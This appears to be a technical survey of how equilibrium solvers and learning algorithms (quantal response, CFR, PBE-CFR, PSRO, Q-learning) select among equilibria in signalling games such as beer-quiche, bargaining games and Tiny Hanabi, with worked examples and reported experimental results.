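The beer-quiche game has four extreme equilibria. In two of them both types drink beer and q is 1/2 or 1, and in the other two both types eat quiche and b is 1/2 or 1. Every point on the segment between the two equilibria in a pair is also an equilibrium. Adding beliefs turns each segment into an L-shaped set, as in Selten's horse. For pooling on quiche, the receiver either fights every beer drinker and believes that they are weak with any probability from 1/2 to 1, or holds a belief of exactly 1/2 and fights with any probability from 1/2 to 1. A complete solver therefore returns two outcomes and infinitely many equilibria, and gives no way to rank them.

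A solver that follows the agent quantal response path from uniform play returns only one equilibrium. At λ = 0, both breakfasts leave the receiver's belief at 0.1. The first steps go as follows:

1. With λ at 0.1, beer is better for the strong sender by 1 and worse for the weak sender by 1, so they drink beer with probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475. The receiver fights a little less after either breakfast, about 48 per cent of the time, because most senders are strong.
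2. The breakfasts now carry some information. The probability of a weak sender is about 0.109 after quiche and 0.091 after beer.
3. The receiver therefore fights slightly more often after quiche than after beer. This makes beer more attractive to both types, so the strong sender moves further towards beer and quiche becomes a clearer sign of weakness.

Solving the equations numerically for larger λ gives:

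| λ | Strong drinks beer | Weak drinks beer | Fight after beer | Fight after quiche | Belief that a quiche eater is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The weak sender first chooses quiche more often, then returns to beer as the receiver becomes more likely to fight quiche eaters. By the end of the path, both types drink beer and the receiver fights anyone who eats quiche.

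No other solution of these equations approaches pooling on quiche. Whatever the receiver does, beer's advantage over quiche is 2 points higher for the strong sender than for the weak one. Since both senders have the same λ, the strong sender is always more likely to drink beer, so the receiver's belief that a beer drinker is weak stays below 0.1. The probability of a fight after beer therefore goes to zero as λ grows, but pooling on quiche requires this probability to be at least 1/2.

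The argument depends on the two types being equally error-prone. When both eat quiche and the receiver fights every beer drinker, the weak sender loses three times as much by slipping as the strong one does. But if the weak sender's λ is less than a third of the strong sender's, the weak sender slips more often, and some solutions lead to quiche. The path that starts from uniform play still leads to beer.

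### Patient learners who experiment

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, reach the same conclusion from a theory of learning that also relies on comparing the two types. They study a very large population of senders and receivers who meet at random in pairs. Each agent has a fixed role and type, and survives to the next period with probability γ. Newcomers replace the agents who die. The agents are Bayesians who think the other side's behaviour is unknown but constant. They put some probability on every possible behaviour, and they expect the response to one signal to tell them nothing about the response to another. After each match they see the signal, the response and the sender's type, but not how the receiver would have responded to a different signal. Senders discount payoffs by a factor of δ per period.

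A sender in this model faces a bandit problem, because each signal has an unknown payoff that the sender can learn about only by sending it. The best policy is to send the signal with the highest Gittins index, which is the best average payoff the sender can expect from trying a signal for a while and stopping if it goes badly. The index therefore includes the value of what the sender learns by trying the signal.

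Suppose that everyone eats quiche and receivers fight anyone who drinks beer. The argument against this steady state has three steps:

1. Two newcomers, one strong and one weak, start with the same beliefs and try beer a few times. Both get into fights and eventually give up, but the strong one never gives up first. At the point where the strong sender stops, a weak sender with the same experience has even less reason to continue.
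2. The more patient the strong senders are, the more often they try beer before giving up. These trials can still be a negligible share of their lives. Fifty beers in a lifetime of 10,000 breakfasts are half a per cent.
3. Most receivers live long enough to see many of these experiments. At least nine in ten come from strong senders, so the receivers learn not to fight beer drinkers. But then strong senders do better with beer.

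Fudenberg and He call a strategy profile patiently stable if it is the limit of steady states as lifetimes become very long and then δ approaches 1. They prove that every such profile is a Nash equilibrium and satisfies what they call the compatibility criterion. The criterion applies when one type strictly prefers to send a signal whenever another type is willing to. The signal must then not raise the second type's probability relative to the first, unless the first type could never gain from sending it. Pooling on quiche violates the criterion. Steady states and their limits always exist in the model, so the patiently stable outcome must be pooling on beer.

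The theorem describes steady states and doesn't show that a population starting elsewhere will reach one. It also takes the limits in a particular order, and Fudenberg and He don't know whether the result holds in the other order. The result also requires patient senders. A completely impatient strong sender who expects beer to raise the chance of a fight by more than one half never tries it, so receivers never get the evidence that would change their minds.

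Fudenberg and He illustrate this with three learners who play each other repeatedly. Two equally likely types choose In or Out, and Out gives everyone 0. If the receiver responds favourably to In, the high type gets 2 and the low type 1. Otherwise they get −2 and −3. The receiver should respond favourably if the probability that In came from the high type is above 1/3. With δ = 0 and slightly pessimistic beliefs, both types choose Out for ever. For one set of initial beliefs, if δ is at least 0.92, the high type ends up always choosing In and the receiver responds favourably. The equilibrium in which both types stay out passes the intuitive criterion, since either type could gain from In, so learning can rule out equilibria that the criterion allows.

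The outcome also depends on what the learners know about each other's payoffs. In *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017), Fudenberg and He replace quiche with an outside option worth 0 and give the receiver a third response that is never optimal but is better for the weak type than for the strong type. A sender who doesn't know the receiver's payoffs may hope for this response, and with some initial beliefs the weak type then experiments more than the strong one. In this case, the equilibrium in which both types stay out satisfies the compatibility criterion. If senders know that the receiver would never choose the third response, the strong type experiments more and that equilibrium is ruled out. When senders have this knowledge and receivers' responses to the signals actually sent are strictly optimal, every patiently stable profile also passes the intuitive criterion.

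### Experiments with reinforcement learners

Reinforcement learners usually experiment at a rate set by the programmer, without calculating what an experiment is worth. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four of them on seven families of signalling games with two types, two signals and two responses. The methods were projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent, an optimistic version of mirror ascent, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep-learning method that they ran with tables. They ran each combination 50 times for 2,000 rounds. Starting strategies were either local (near an equilibrium) or global (spread over all possible strategies). A run counted as converged if it ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium.

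Beer-quiche fits their description of the multiple-pooling family, which has several pooling equilibria in pure strategies and no separating one, meaning one in which each type sends its own signal. The shares of runs that converged in this family, and in one with a single, partly mixed equilibrium, were:

| Family and start | Projected gradient | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
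| Several pooling equilibria, local | 56% | 52% | 48% | 88% |
| Several pooling equilibria, global | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One partly mixed equilibrium, local or global | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These percentages count runs that approach any of the pure equilibria, so they don't show how many approached each one. The failures with several pooling equilibria were also mild. From local starts, the first three methods ended at an average distance of about 0.02, just outside the tolerance. PPO's lead is hard to interpret because each of its rounds contains 512 games and 16 updates per player, while a round of the other methods is a single step calculated from exact expected payoffs.

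In the other five families, nearly every run converged. Two of these families had more than one pure equilibrium. One, modelled on Spence's job market, had a pooling and a separating equilibrium, and the other had two separating equilibria. Sahitaj and colleagues found that a run's starting point, not the choice of algorithm, determined which equilibrium it reached.

Their theorem explains why learners stay near an equilibrium once they are close. If every signal is in use, a strict equilibrium attracts nearby learners under mirror ascent. An equilibrium is strict when each type and the receiver have a single best choice everywhere. The theorem doesn't cover pooling equilibria, which leave a signal unused. Both pooling outcomes in beer-quiche can be strict if the receiver always fights after the unused breakfast, believing that the sender is probably weak, so strictness doesn't distinguish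 between them.

### When talk is free

In beer-quiche the signal itself affects the sender's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, contrasts such games with cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows and the receiver ignores them. Garrido-Merchán identifies this equilibrium with a familiar result in machine learning, where agents don't use the communication channel they have.

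Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, paired a Q-learning sender with a receiver who always responds optimally to the sender's current strategy. The sender sees a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)² and the sender's is −(y − x − b)², where b is now the sender's bias towards higher numbers. When b = 0, the sender leaves babbling even if it starts there. Calvano and colleagues prove that, in their baseline setting, every stable outcome achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication.

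Full honesty is the best equilibrium for both players, but the learner's own exploration may make it unstable. Suppose there are 21 equally spaced values of x and the sender picks a random message 10 per cent of the time. The receiver corrects for this by choosing a y that is a tenth of the way from the message to the average of 1/2. If x is 0.95, the honest message leads to y = 0.905, while the message "1" leads to exactly 0.95. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate, and in the simulations messages near each end of the range merged.

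With a positive bias, no outcome is stable. The simulated sender used one message for all values above a threshold. Below the threshold, it constantly changed its messages but stayed close to full revelation. Both players did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory. This outcome is a cycle, so an enumeration of equilibria wouldn't contain it.

### Three settings that the game does not contain

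The learning rules from the earlier sections reach both sequential equilibria of the beer-quiche game. If CFR starts from uniform play and updates both players simultaneously, the receiver first stops fighting, then the weak sender eats quiche, and the receiver starts fighting quiche eaters. From the fourteenth iteration on, both types drink beer. If CFR instead starts with regret totals that make both types eat quiche and the receiver fight beer drinkers, it stays there, as it did at the non-sequential equilibrium of Selten's horse.

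Learning rates matter as well. Suppose each player follows the gradient of their own average payoff in very small steps. Let s and w be the probabilities that the strong and weak senders drink beer. The rates of change are

- 0.9(1 − 2(b − q)) for s and 0.1(−1 − 2(b − q)) for w;
- 0.1w − 0.9s for b and 0.1(1 − w) − 0.9(1 − s) for q.

At the start, both types choose each breakfast half the time and the receiver never fights after quiche. The outcome depends on two other numbers:

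| Initial probability of a fight after beer | Receiver's learning rate, relative to the sender's | Both types end up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | quiche |
| 0.8 | 1 | beer |
| 1 | 4 | beer |

The strong sender is giving up beer because it leads to fights, while the receiver is learning that most beer drinkers are strong, and the outcome depends on which happens first. If the strong sender gives up beer first, the remaining beer drinkers are all weak, and the receiver's habit of fighting them becomes correct. With the receiver starting at 1, the outcome changes when the receiver learns about 2.4 times as fast as the sender.

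Exploration can eventually move learners from pooling on quiche to nearly pooling on beer. Suppose both types eat quiche, but every move has a minimum probability of 0.01. Then 90 per cent of beer drinkers are strong, and the receiver gradually stops fighting them. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 6,000 updates before the strong sender has any reason to switch to beer. In the only equilibrium with these minimum probabilities, the strong sender drinks beer 99 per cent of the time, the weak sender eats quiche 9 per cent of the time, and the receiver fights about half of the quiche eaters. As the minimum shrinks, this equilibrium approaches pooling on beer with q = 1/2, whereas the quantal response path ends at q = 1.

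The outcome also depends on how exploration declines. Programmers often reduce it as a learner's visits to an information set accumulate. Suppose each type explores with a probability inversely proportional to its number of visits. The strong type comes up nine times as often, so it explores at one-ninth of the weak type's rate. While both types otherwise eat quiche, equal numbers of experimental beers then come from each type. The receiver's belief after seeing beer is exactly 1/2, where fighting and not fighting are equally good, so chance can decide whether pooling on quiche survives. If the probability of exploring is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, only a quarter of the experimental beers come from weak senders, and the receiver learns not to fight.

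## General-sum games too large for algebra: regret minimisation with beliefs

The beer-quiche game has four information sets, and a complete solver can list all its equilibria. In a game with thousands of information sets, the symbolic method that solved Selten's horse would not finish in a practical amount of time. CFR can handle such games, but it stops learning at positions that play no longer reaches. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) adds explicit beliefs to CFR so that it keeps learning there. The resulting algorithm, PBE-CFR, looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which restricts off-path beliefs less than a sequential equilibrium does.

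### Two families of games

GenGoof generalises the card game Goofspiel. The version with four moves, GenGoof₄, has three rounds. In each round, chance draws one of four outcomes without replacement, and both players see it. Player 1 then chooses one of four moves, and player 2 chooses one of four without seeing player 1's choice. When Konicki and colleagues create the game, they pick a random reward between 0 and 10 for each player for every combination of outcome and moves. The players see the rewards at the end of each round, and each player's payoff is the sum of their own rewards. The two players' rewards are independent, so the game is general-sum.

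Chance has 4 · 3 · 2 = 24 possible sequences of draws, and the players have 16 combinations of moves per round, so GenGoof₄ has 24 · 16³ = 98,304 leaves. It has 12,680 information sets. GenGoof₅, with five moves and four rounds, has about 47 million leaves. PrivateGenGoof has the same moves and rewards, but neither player sees the draw before moving, and player 2 sees player 1's move.

Bargain is a negotiation over a pool of items of three types. Chance gives each player private values for the items, chosen so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each player. For example, if the pool has three items of the first type, one of the second and two of the third, player 1 might value each item at 2, 2 and 1 respectively, and player 2 at 0, 4 and 3. If player 1 gets all the items of the first type and player 2 gets the rest, their shares are worth 6 to player 1 and 10 to player 2. Each player also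 has a private outside offer, which they receive if the negotiation fails.

On each turn, a player accepts the last proposal, walks away or proposes a new split. A player who proposes a split can also truthfully reveal whether their outside offer is worth more than 5. The game lasts up to five rounds, each player has one turn per round, and payoffs shrink by 1 per cent per round. The example pool has 24 possible splits, so ten turns allow about 6 × 10¹³ sequences of proposals, not counting the private information.

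### Ranking positions by plausibility

A player at an off-path information set needs some account of how play got there. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, provides one with a plausibility order. This is a ranking of all positions in the tree from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, that follows three rules:

1. No move leads to a position more plausible than the one before it.
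2. At every information set, at least one move preserves plausibility, meaning that the positions before and after it rank equally. A move that does so at one position of an information set does so at all of them.
3. Every chance move preserves plausibility.

An assessment is AGM-consistent if, under some plausibility order, the moves with positive probability are exactly those that preserve plausibility, and the positions with positive belief are exactly the most plausible ones in their information set. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose 1985 theory describes how to revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them.

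Bonanno defines a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as an assessment that is sequentially rational, AGM-consistent and compatible with Bayes' rule. He also applies Bayes' rule off the path of play, so once a player assigns probabilities to equally plausible positions there, later beliefs must follow from those probabilities. Konicki and colleagues' definition requires Bayes' rule only at information sets that play reaches. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's earlier definition, from 1991, covered only a restricted class of games.

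Konicki and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small tree from Bonanno's paper. Player 1 chooses a, b, c or d. The game ends after a or d. After b or c, player 2 chooses e or f without knowing which of the two player 1 chose. The strategies are a and e, and player 2 believes that any deviation was c. Many payoffs make these choices optimal, for example:

| Play | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
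| a | 2 | 1 |
| b, then e | 1 | 0 |
| b, then f | 3 | 1 |
| c, then e | 0 | 2 |
| c, then f | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 |

Against e, player 1 gets 2 from a and at most 1 from anything else. Player 2, who believes in c, gets 2 from e and 0 from f. It remains to find a plausibility order. The position after a must tie with the start, and the positions after b, c and d must rank lower. Player 2's belief puts c above b. Because player 2 plays e, the positions before and after e tie, and those after f rank lower. The following order meets all these requirements:

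| Rank | Positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | start; a |
| 1 | c; c then e |
| 3 | c then f |
| 4 | b; b then e |
| 5 | d |
| 6 | b then f |

Other orders work too, since d could go anywhere below the start.

Showing that no order exists can be just as quick. In Bonanno's three-player example, where the strategies prescribe c and d, a limit argument excluded player 3's belief that play came through b and e. A plausibility order excludes it with two comparisons. The position after b and d ties with b because player 2 plays d, while the position after b and e ranks below b. Player 3 therefore can't believe that play came through b and e when the position after b and d is in the same information set. A computer can check this by building the ranking from the strategies, adding the beliefs one information set at a time, and stopping at the first contradiction.

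### What the weaker condition lets through

Every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is subgame perfect. The first two differ because of the sizes of mistakes. Suppose players make mistakes whose probabilities are powers of a small number ε. A position's rank can then be the exponent of ε in its probability, and a given mistake adds the same amount to the rank from every position in the information set. In the table above, f adds 2 to the rank after both b and c. Sequential equilibrium requires such a ranking, which Bonanno calls choice measurable, while AGM-consistency requires only an order.

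*Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016) gives an example of a belief that perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows but sequential equilibrium doesn't. Player 1 should choose d but may slip to a, b or c. Player 2, who can't tell the slips apart, rules out a and gives b probability 1/3 and c probability 2/3. Player 2 should then choose e. If player 2 slips to f after a or b, the next player considers a and b equally likely. But player 2 doesn't know which slip occurred, so f can't be evidence for a. The paper also defines two intermediate concepts that exclude beliefs like this. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2014) identifies the full set of conditions that make a perfect Bayesian equilibrium sequential, which are choice measurability and a common set of prior probabilities that keeps the odds between two positions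 unchanged when the same move follows both.

In a sequential equilibrium of Guess-the-Ace, player 2 must assign probability 1/52 to the top card being the ace of spades. A plausibility order only has to rank the two positions that follow a question as less plausible than the start. It may therefore rank the ace as more plausible than the other cards, which makes player 2 certain of the ace and "yes" the best answer. This bad answer is then part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense, although sequential equilibrium excludes it.

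### PBE-CFR step by step

Where CFR weights a position by the probability that chance and the opponent bring play there, PBE-CFR uses the player's belief in it. It starts with uniform strategies and beliefs and repeats the following steps:

1. For each move a at information set I, calculate the believed value V(I, a) = Σ μ(h) · U(h, a), summed over the positions h in I. Here U(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from making move a at h if everyone follows the current strategies afterwards.
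2. Use these values to update the regret totals and set the next strategy by regret matching, as in CFR.
3. Recalculate the beliefs for the new strategies. If play reaches I with positive probability, use Bayes' rule. Otherwise, build a plausibility order from the strategies and divide the belief equally among the most plausible positions in I.

After the last iteration, the program averages the strategies and recalculates the beliefs. The average gives every iteration equal weight, whereas CFR weights iterations by reach probabilities.

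In the small game above, player 2 initially considers b and c equally likely. Under these beliefs, e is worth 1 and f is worth 1/2, so their regrets are +1/4 and −1/4, and player 2 switches to e. Player 1's average payoffs are 2 from a, 2 from b, 1/2 from c and 1 from d, so player 1 plays a and b half the time each. By Bayes' rule, player 2 is now certain that player 1 chose b, against which f is better than e by 1. After the second iteration, player 2 plays f three-quarters of the time, which raises player 1's payoff from b to 2.5. From the seventh iteration on, player 1 chooses b and player 2 chooses f, for payoffs of 3 and 1. This is a different perfect Bayesian equilibrium from the one in the example. As with CFR, the starting point determines which equilibrium the program finds.

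### What the theorem and the tests cover

Konicki and colleagues state a convergence theorem for two-player zero-sum games. After T iterations, the regret at each information set is at most the payoff range times the number of moves, divided by √T. With a payoff range of 30 and four moves, this bound falls to 0.01 after 144 million iterations. The proof assumes that the believed regret of the average strategy is no higher than the average believed regret of the strategies used during the run. For ordinary CFR, a similar step relies on the reach weights, which PBE-CFR leaves out.

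The assumption can fail in Guess-the-Ace. Suppose the tree has two positions after the shuffle, one with the ace on top and one without. Working through the pseudocode by hand shows that, with equal beliefs, yes and no are both worth $500 to player 2, so neither gains any regret. Asking costs player 1 $500, so player 1 always stops from the second iteration on. The two positions after a question are then off-path and equally plausible, so the program keeps giving them equal belief. Player 2 therefore says yes half the time, however long the program runs.

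The pseudocode is ambiguous about whether the final average includes the uniform strategy from the first iteration. If it does, player 1 still asks with probability 1/(2T). Bayes' rule then gives the ace a probability of 1/52, and player 2's regret is $481 for every T, which contradicts the theorem. If it doesn't, the regret is zero, but only because player 2 believes that the ace is on top half the time. The answer depends on how the tree represents the shuffle. If the tree instead has 52 positions, one for each possible top card, equal beliefs are correct and player 2 learns to say no.

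PrivateGenGoof has the same feature, because chance draws its outcomes with unequal probabilities and neither player sees them. When player 1 stops playing a move, player 2 keeps learning how to answer it as if all outcomes were equally likely. Equal division can also violate Bonanno's version of Bayes' rule. Suppose player 1 makes an unexpected offer in Bargain, and player 2 thinks player 1's outside offer is equally likely to be high or low. If player 1 then makes a proposal that a player with a high outside offer makes 90 per cent of the time and a player with a low one makes 10 per cent of the time, Bonanno's definition requires a belief of 0.9 in the high offer, but PBE-CFR resets it to 1/2.

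For general-sum games, Konicki and colleagues rely on measurement. They ran PBE-CFR on about 1,200 games derived from PrivateGenGoof₄ and 800 from PrivateGenGoof₅. For each solution, they found the information set where a player could gain the most by changing one move, and averaged this worst regret over the games:

| Iterations | PrivateGenGoof₄ | PrivateGenGoof₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
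| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

Payoffs run up to 30 and 40 in the two families, so these regrets are small, but they fall slowly with further computation. Ten times as many iterations reduce them by 30 and 15 per cent, whereas an error proportional to 1/√T would fall by 68 per cent. The regrets also measure only the gain from changing a single move. By the one-shot deviation principle, checking single changes is enough if a player's beliefs at successive information sets are consistent with each other, but dividing beliefs equally doesn't ensure that.

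PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR on the same games, but the times were of the same order of magnitude. PBE-CFR's worst-case time is proportional to the number of iterations, the size of the tree and the square of the largest number of moves at any information set.

### Growing a smaller game by reinforcement learning

A computer can't store the full tree of Bargain, but it can simulate plays of the game. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses such simulations to estimate a smaller game, the empirical game, and then solves that. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues automated the process with policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Starting from one or a few strategies per player, PSRO repeats four steps:

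1. Simulate the current strategies against each other to estimate their payoffs.
2. Solve the resulting empirical game. Researchers call the algorithm for this step the meta-strategy solver.
3. For each player, use reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a best response to the solution.
4. Add the new strategies to the empirical game.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start with only rock would both learn paper. In the game with rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both to play paper, so they learn scissors next. With all three moves, the solver finds the equilibrium, which is to play each move with probability 1/3, and no new strategy does better. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the main problem as finding a small set of strategies that still represents the original game well.

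Most versions of PSRO store the empirical game as a table of whole strategies, which has no off-path information sets where a refinement could apply. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) stores it as a tree and leaves out some chance events to keep it small. In the version that Konicki and colleagues use, from *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), each branch stands for a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Each round adds branches at no more than M information sets, favouring those where the new policy gains the most. In the 2025 paper, solving the empirical game for a subgame-perfect equilibrium led to a good model faster than solving for an unrefined Nash equilibrium.

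The choice of solver matters because the new strategies are responses to its solution. In the game with Out and In, suppose the solver returns the equilibrium with the empty threat. Player 1's best response to Punish is Out, which adds nothing to the model. If the solver returns Accept instead, player 1's best response is In, which extends the model into a part of the tree that play had not reached.

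### Did the refined solver help?

Konicki and colleagues compared PBE-CFR with ordinary CFR as the meta-strategy solver, running both for 500 iterations on each empirical game. To evaluate each empirical game, they used CFR to compute one of its Nash equilibria, whichever solver had guided the game's growth, and measured how much the players could gain by deviating from that equilibrium in the original game.

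In Bargain, neither solver was clearly better over 25 trials, and regret fell to about zero with both. The Nash solver was slightly ahead at M = 4 and the perfect Bayesian solver at M = 8. In GenGoof₄, the perfect Bayesian solver mostly reached lower regret, but each setting had only five trials. Konicki and colleagues show the advantage as curves with 95 per cent confidence intervals and don't give an average gain, so the evidence supports an advantage but not an estimate of its size.

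They suggest that the difference comes from hidden information. Player 2 never sees player 1's current move in GenGoof₄, so as the model grows, it gains many information sets with several positions. In Bargain, the players often reveal their signals, so large parts of the model have information sets with only one position. Hidden information can't be the whole explanation, since the empty threat in the game with Out and In doesn't need it. The test also measures only the regret of an unrefined Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether the refined solver's own strategies are better after mistakes.

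### The error in the model

An exact equilibrium of an empirical game can be a poor strategy in the original game. If the empirical game for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper, both players choosing paper is an exact equilibrium with zero regret. In the full game, either player could win every round by switching to scissors.

Estimated payoffs add a different error. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, a player at an exact equilibrium of the model can gain at most 2δ in the original game by switching to another strategy in the model. More simulations reduce δ only slowly. If a payoff is the sum of three rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, its standard deviation is 5, so an average of 100 simulated payoffs is typically off by 0.5, and an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 250,000 simulations. A solver regret of 0.01 is therefore often negligible next to the sampling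 error.

Leaving out chance events also causes error. In one of the GenGoof₄ settings, the model never includes the third-round draw, so its equilibrium strategies can't depend on that draw. Reinforcement learning may also miss a profitable deviation, so a regret estimated with a learned best response can be too low. If PSRO stops when its learner finds no improvement, the strategies may still be far from equilibrium.

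Some methods for large games do bound the total error. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2025), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, simplify an auction by allowing only certain bids and including the bidders' public beliefs in the state of the game. They solve the simplified auction by dynamic programming and prove an upper limit on what a bidder could gain by deviating. They consider this limit essential because the auction may have no equilibrium, and even if it has one, an algorithm may not converge.

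## Tiny Hanabi and a team game: which equilibrium independent learners find

In Tiny Hanabi, both players always get the same payoff, so neither has a reason to deceive the other, but they can still settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both than another. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game as a small test for methods aimed at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. OpenSpiel's *Available games* describes it as "simplified Hanabi with just two turns".

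Chance deals each player one of two cards, d0 or d1, with equal probability. Player 0 looks at their own card and chooses a0, a1 or a2. Player 1 sees this move and their own card, but not player 0's card, and chooses one of the same three moves. Player 0 therefore has two information sets, and player 1 has six, one for each combination of their own card and player 0's move. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, give the payoffs:

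| Player 0's card and move | Player 1 has d0, plays a0 | a1 | a2 | Player 1 has d1, plays a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d0, a0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| d0, a1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| d0, a2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| d1, a0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| d1, a1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| d1, a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If both players always choose a1, they score 8 on every deal without communicating. For them to score 10 every time, player 1 has to work out player 0's card from player 0's move. When player 0 holds d1, only a0 can lead to 10 whichever card player 1 holds, so player 0 must play a0 only with d1 and play a2 with d0. Player 1 then answers a2 with a0 when holding d0 and with a2 when holding d1, and answers a0 with a2 when holding d0 and with a0 when holding d1.

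### Five conventions

Player 1 should always answer a1 with a1, which pays 8 instead of 4 on every deal. Sequential equilibrium requires this answer even if player 0 never plays a1. If player 0 doesn't randomise, only five of the nine possible plans can then be part of a sequential equilibrium:

| Player 0 with d0 | Player 0 with d1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | a1 | 8 |
| a2 | a1 | 9 |
| a0 | a1 | 9 |
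| a1 | a0 | 9 |
| a2 | a0 | 10 |

In the second row, player 0 scores 8 with d1 and could do better only by playing a0 and getting the right responses from player 1. If player 1 answers a0 with a2 whatever card they hold, a0 scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. Player 0 therefore stays with a1, so player 1 never sees a0 and has no reason to change the response. To improve, both players would have to change together. In the third row, player 0 already uses a0 for d0, which leaves no good signal for d1.

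Nash equilibrium allows even worse outcomes. For example, the pair averages 5 if player 0 always plays a0, player 1 always answers it with a2, and player 1 would answer wrongly if player 0 played a1. Sequential equilibrium excludes this, but it doesn't distinguish between the rows that score 8, 9 and 10.

### The equilibrium that Gambit returns

OpenSpiel contains games and learning algorithms for zero-sum, general-sum and cooperative play, and functions that calculate exploitability. Gambit's OpenSpiel tutorial loads Tiny Hanabi into Gambit and takes the first equilibrium listed by the linear complementarity solver. In this equilibrium, Player 0 plays a2 with d0 and a1 with d1. Player 1 answers a0 with a2 and a1 with a1, whichever card they hold, and answers a2 correctly. The equilibrium is in the second row of the table, with an average of 9.

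The equilibrium is also sequential, but only if player 1 considers player 0's two cards equally likely after an unexpected a0. If player 1 holds d0, answering a2 is best when player 0 is at least as likely to hold d1 as d0. If player 1 holds d1, answering a2 is best when player 0 is at least as likely to hold d0 as d1. Player 0 can't see player 1's card, so a slip to a0 can't depend on it, and consistency requires the same belief in both cases. Both conditions then hold only if player 0's cards are equally likely, which makes a0 and a2 equally good answers.

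The solver's conditions don't rank equilibria, but the game is small enough to find the best one by trying every pair of pure strategies. Player 0 has 9 and player 1 has 729, so there are 6,561 pairs. The best average score is 10, reached by nine pairs that differ only in how player 1 would answer a1. Randomising can't do better, because a randomised pair's score is a weighted average of the pure pairs' scores.

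This search soon becomes impossible in larger games. Sokota and colleagues note that finding even an approximately best joint strategy is NEXP-complete in general, so the worst cases take exponential time. Two players with identical payoffs can instead find a Nash equilibrium by taking turns playing best responses until neither can improve, but its score can be arbitrarily far from the best.

### What one hand can show

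The tutorial then trains two independent tabular Q-learners for 30,000 episodes, turns off exploration and plays a single hand. In the printed run, both players hold d1, player 0 plays a0, player 1 answers with a0, and they score 10. In the computed equilibrium, player 0 plays a1 on this deal and the pair scores 8. The tutorial's text describes a different run, in which both players hold d0, player 0 plays a2, player 1 answers with a0, and they also score 10. Those moves match the computed equilibrium.

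Each hand shows only one of player 0's two choices and one of player 1's six. The printed hand fits two rows of the table of conventions, one averaging 9 and the other 10. The other hand also fits one row with each average. Both hands fit the best convention, so the two runs may have learned the same strategies. The mismatch in the first run therefore doesn't show that the learners failed to find an equilibrium. The match in the second is only weak evidence that they found Gambit's.

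A score of 10 on one hand is also weak evidence of the average score. Two players choosing at random would score 10 on either of these deals with probability 2/9. Suppose player 0 has learned the best convention, but player 1 answers a0 with a0 whatever card they hold. This pair would produce the printed hand, but it scores 0 when player 0 holds d1 and player 1 holds d0, and its average is 7.5. Player 1 could raise the average by 2.5 by correcting the answer, and player 0 could raise it by 1.5 by playing a1 with d1.

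### A full check

The two learners' tables contain only 24 numbers, six for player 0 and eighteen for player 1, so a complete check is easy:

1. Read off the preferred move at all eight information sets, and note any near-ties that a little more training could reverse.
2. Play all four deals and average the scores. This gives the exact average without sampling.
3. Hold one player's strategy fixed, calculate the other's best response and record the gain. Then do the same with the roles reversed. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if both gains are zero.
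4. Check player 1's answers to moves that player 0 never makes. For a sequential equilibrium, a single belief about player 0's card must justify the answers for both of player 1's cards.
5. Compare the average with 10, because a pair that averages 8 or 9 can pass steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat the training with many random seeds and count how often each convention appears.

The number of seeds matters because different runs can end in different equilibria. If half of all runs reach the best convention, an estimate of that share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 32 runs and 5 with 100.

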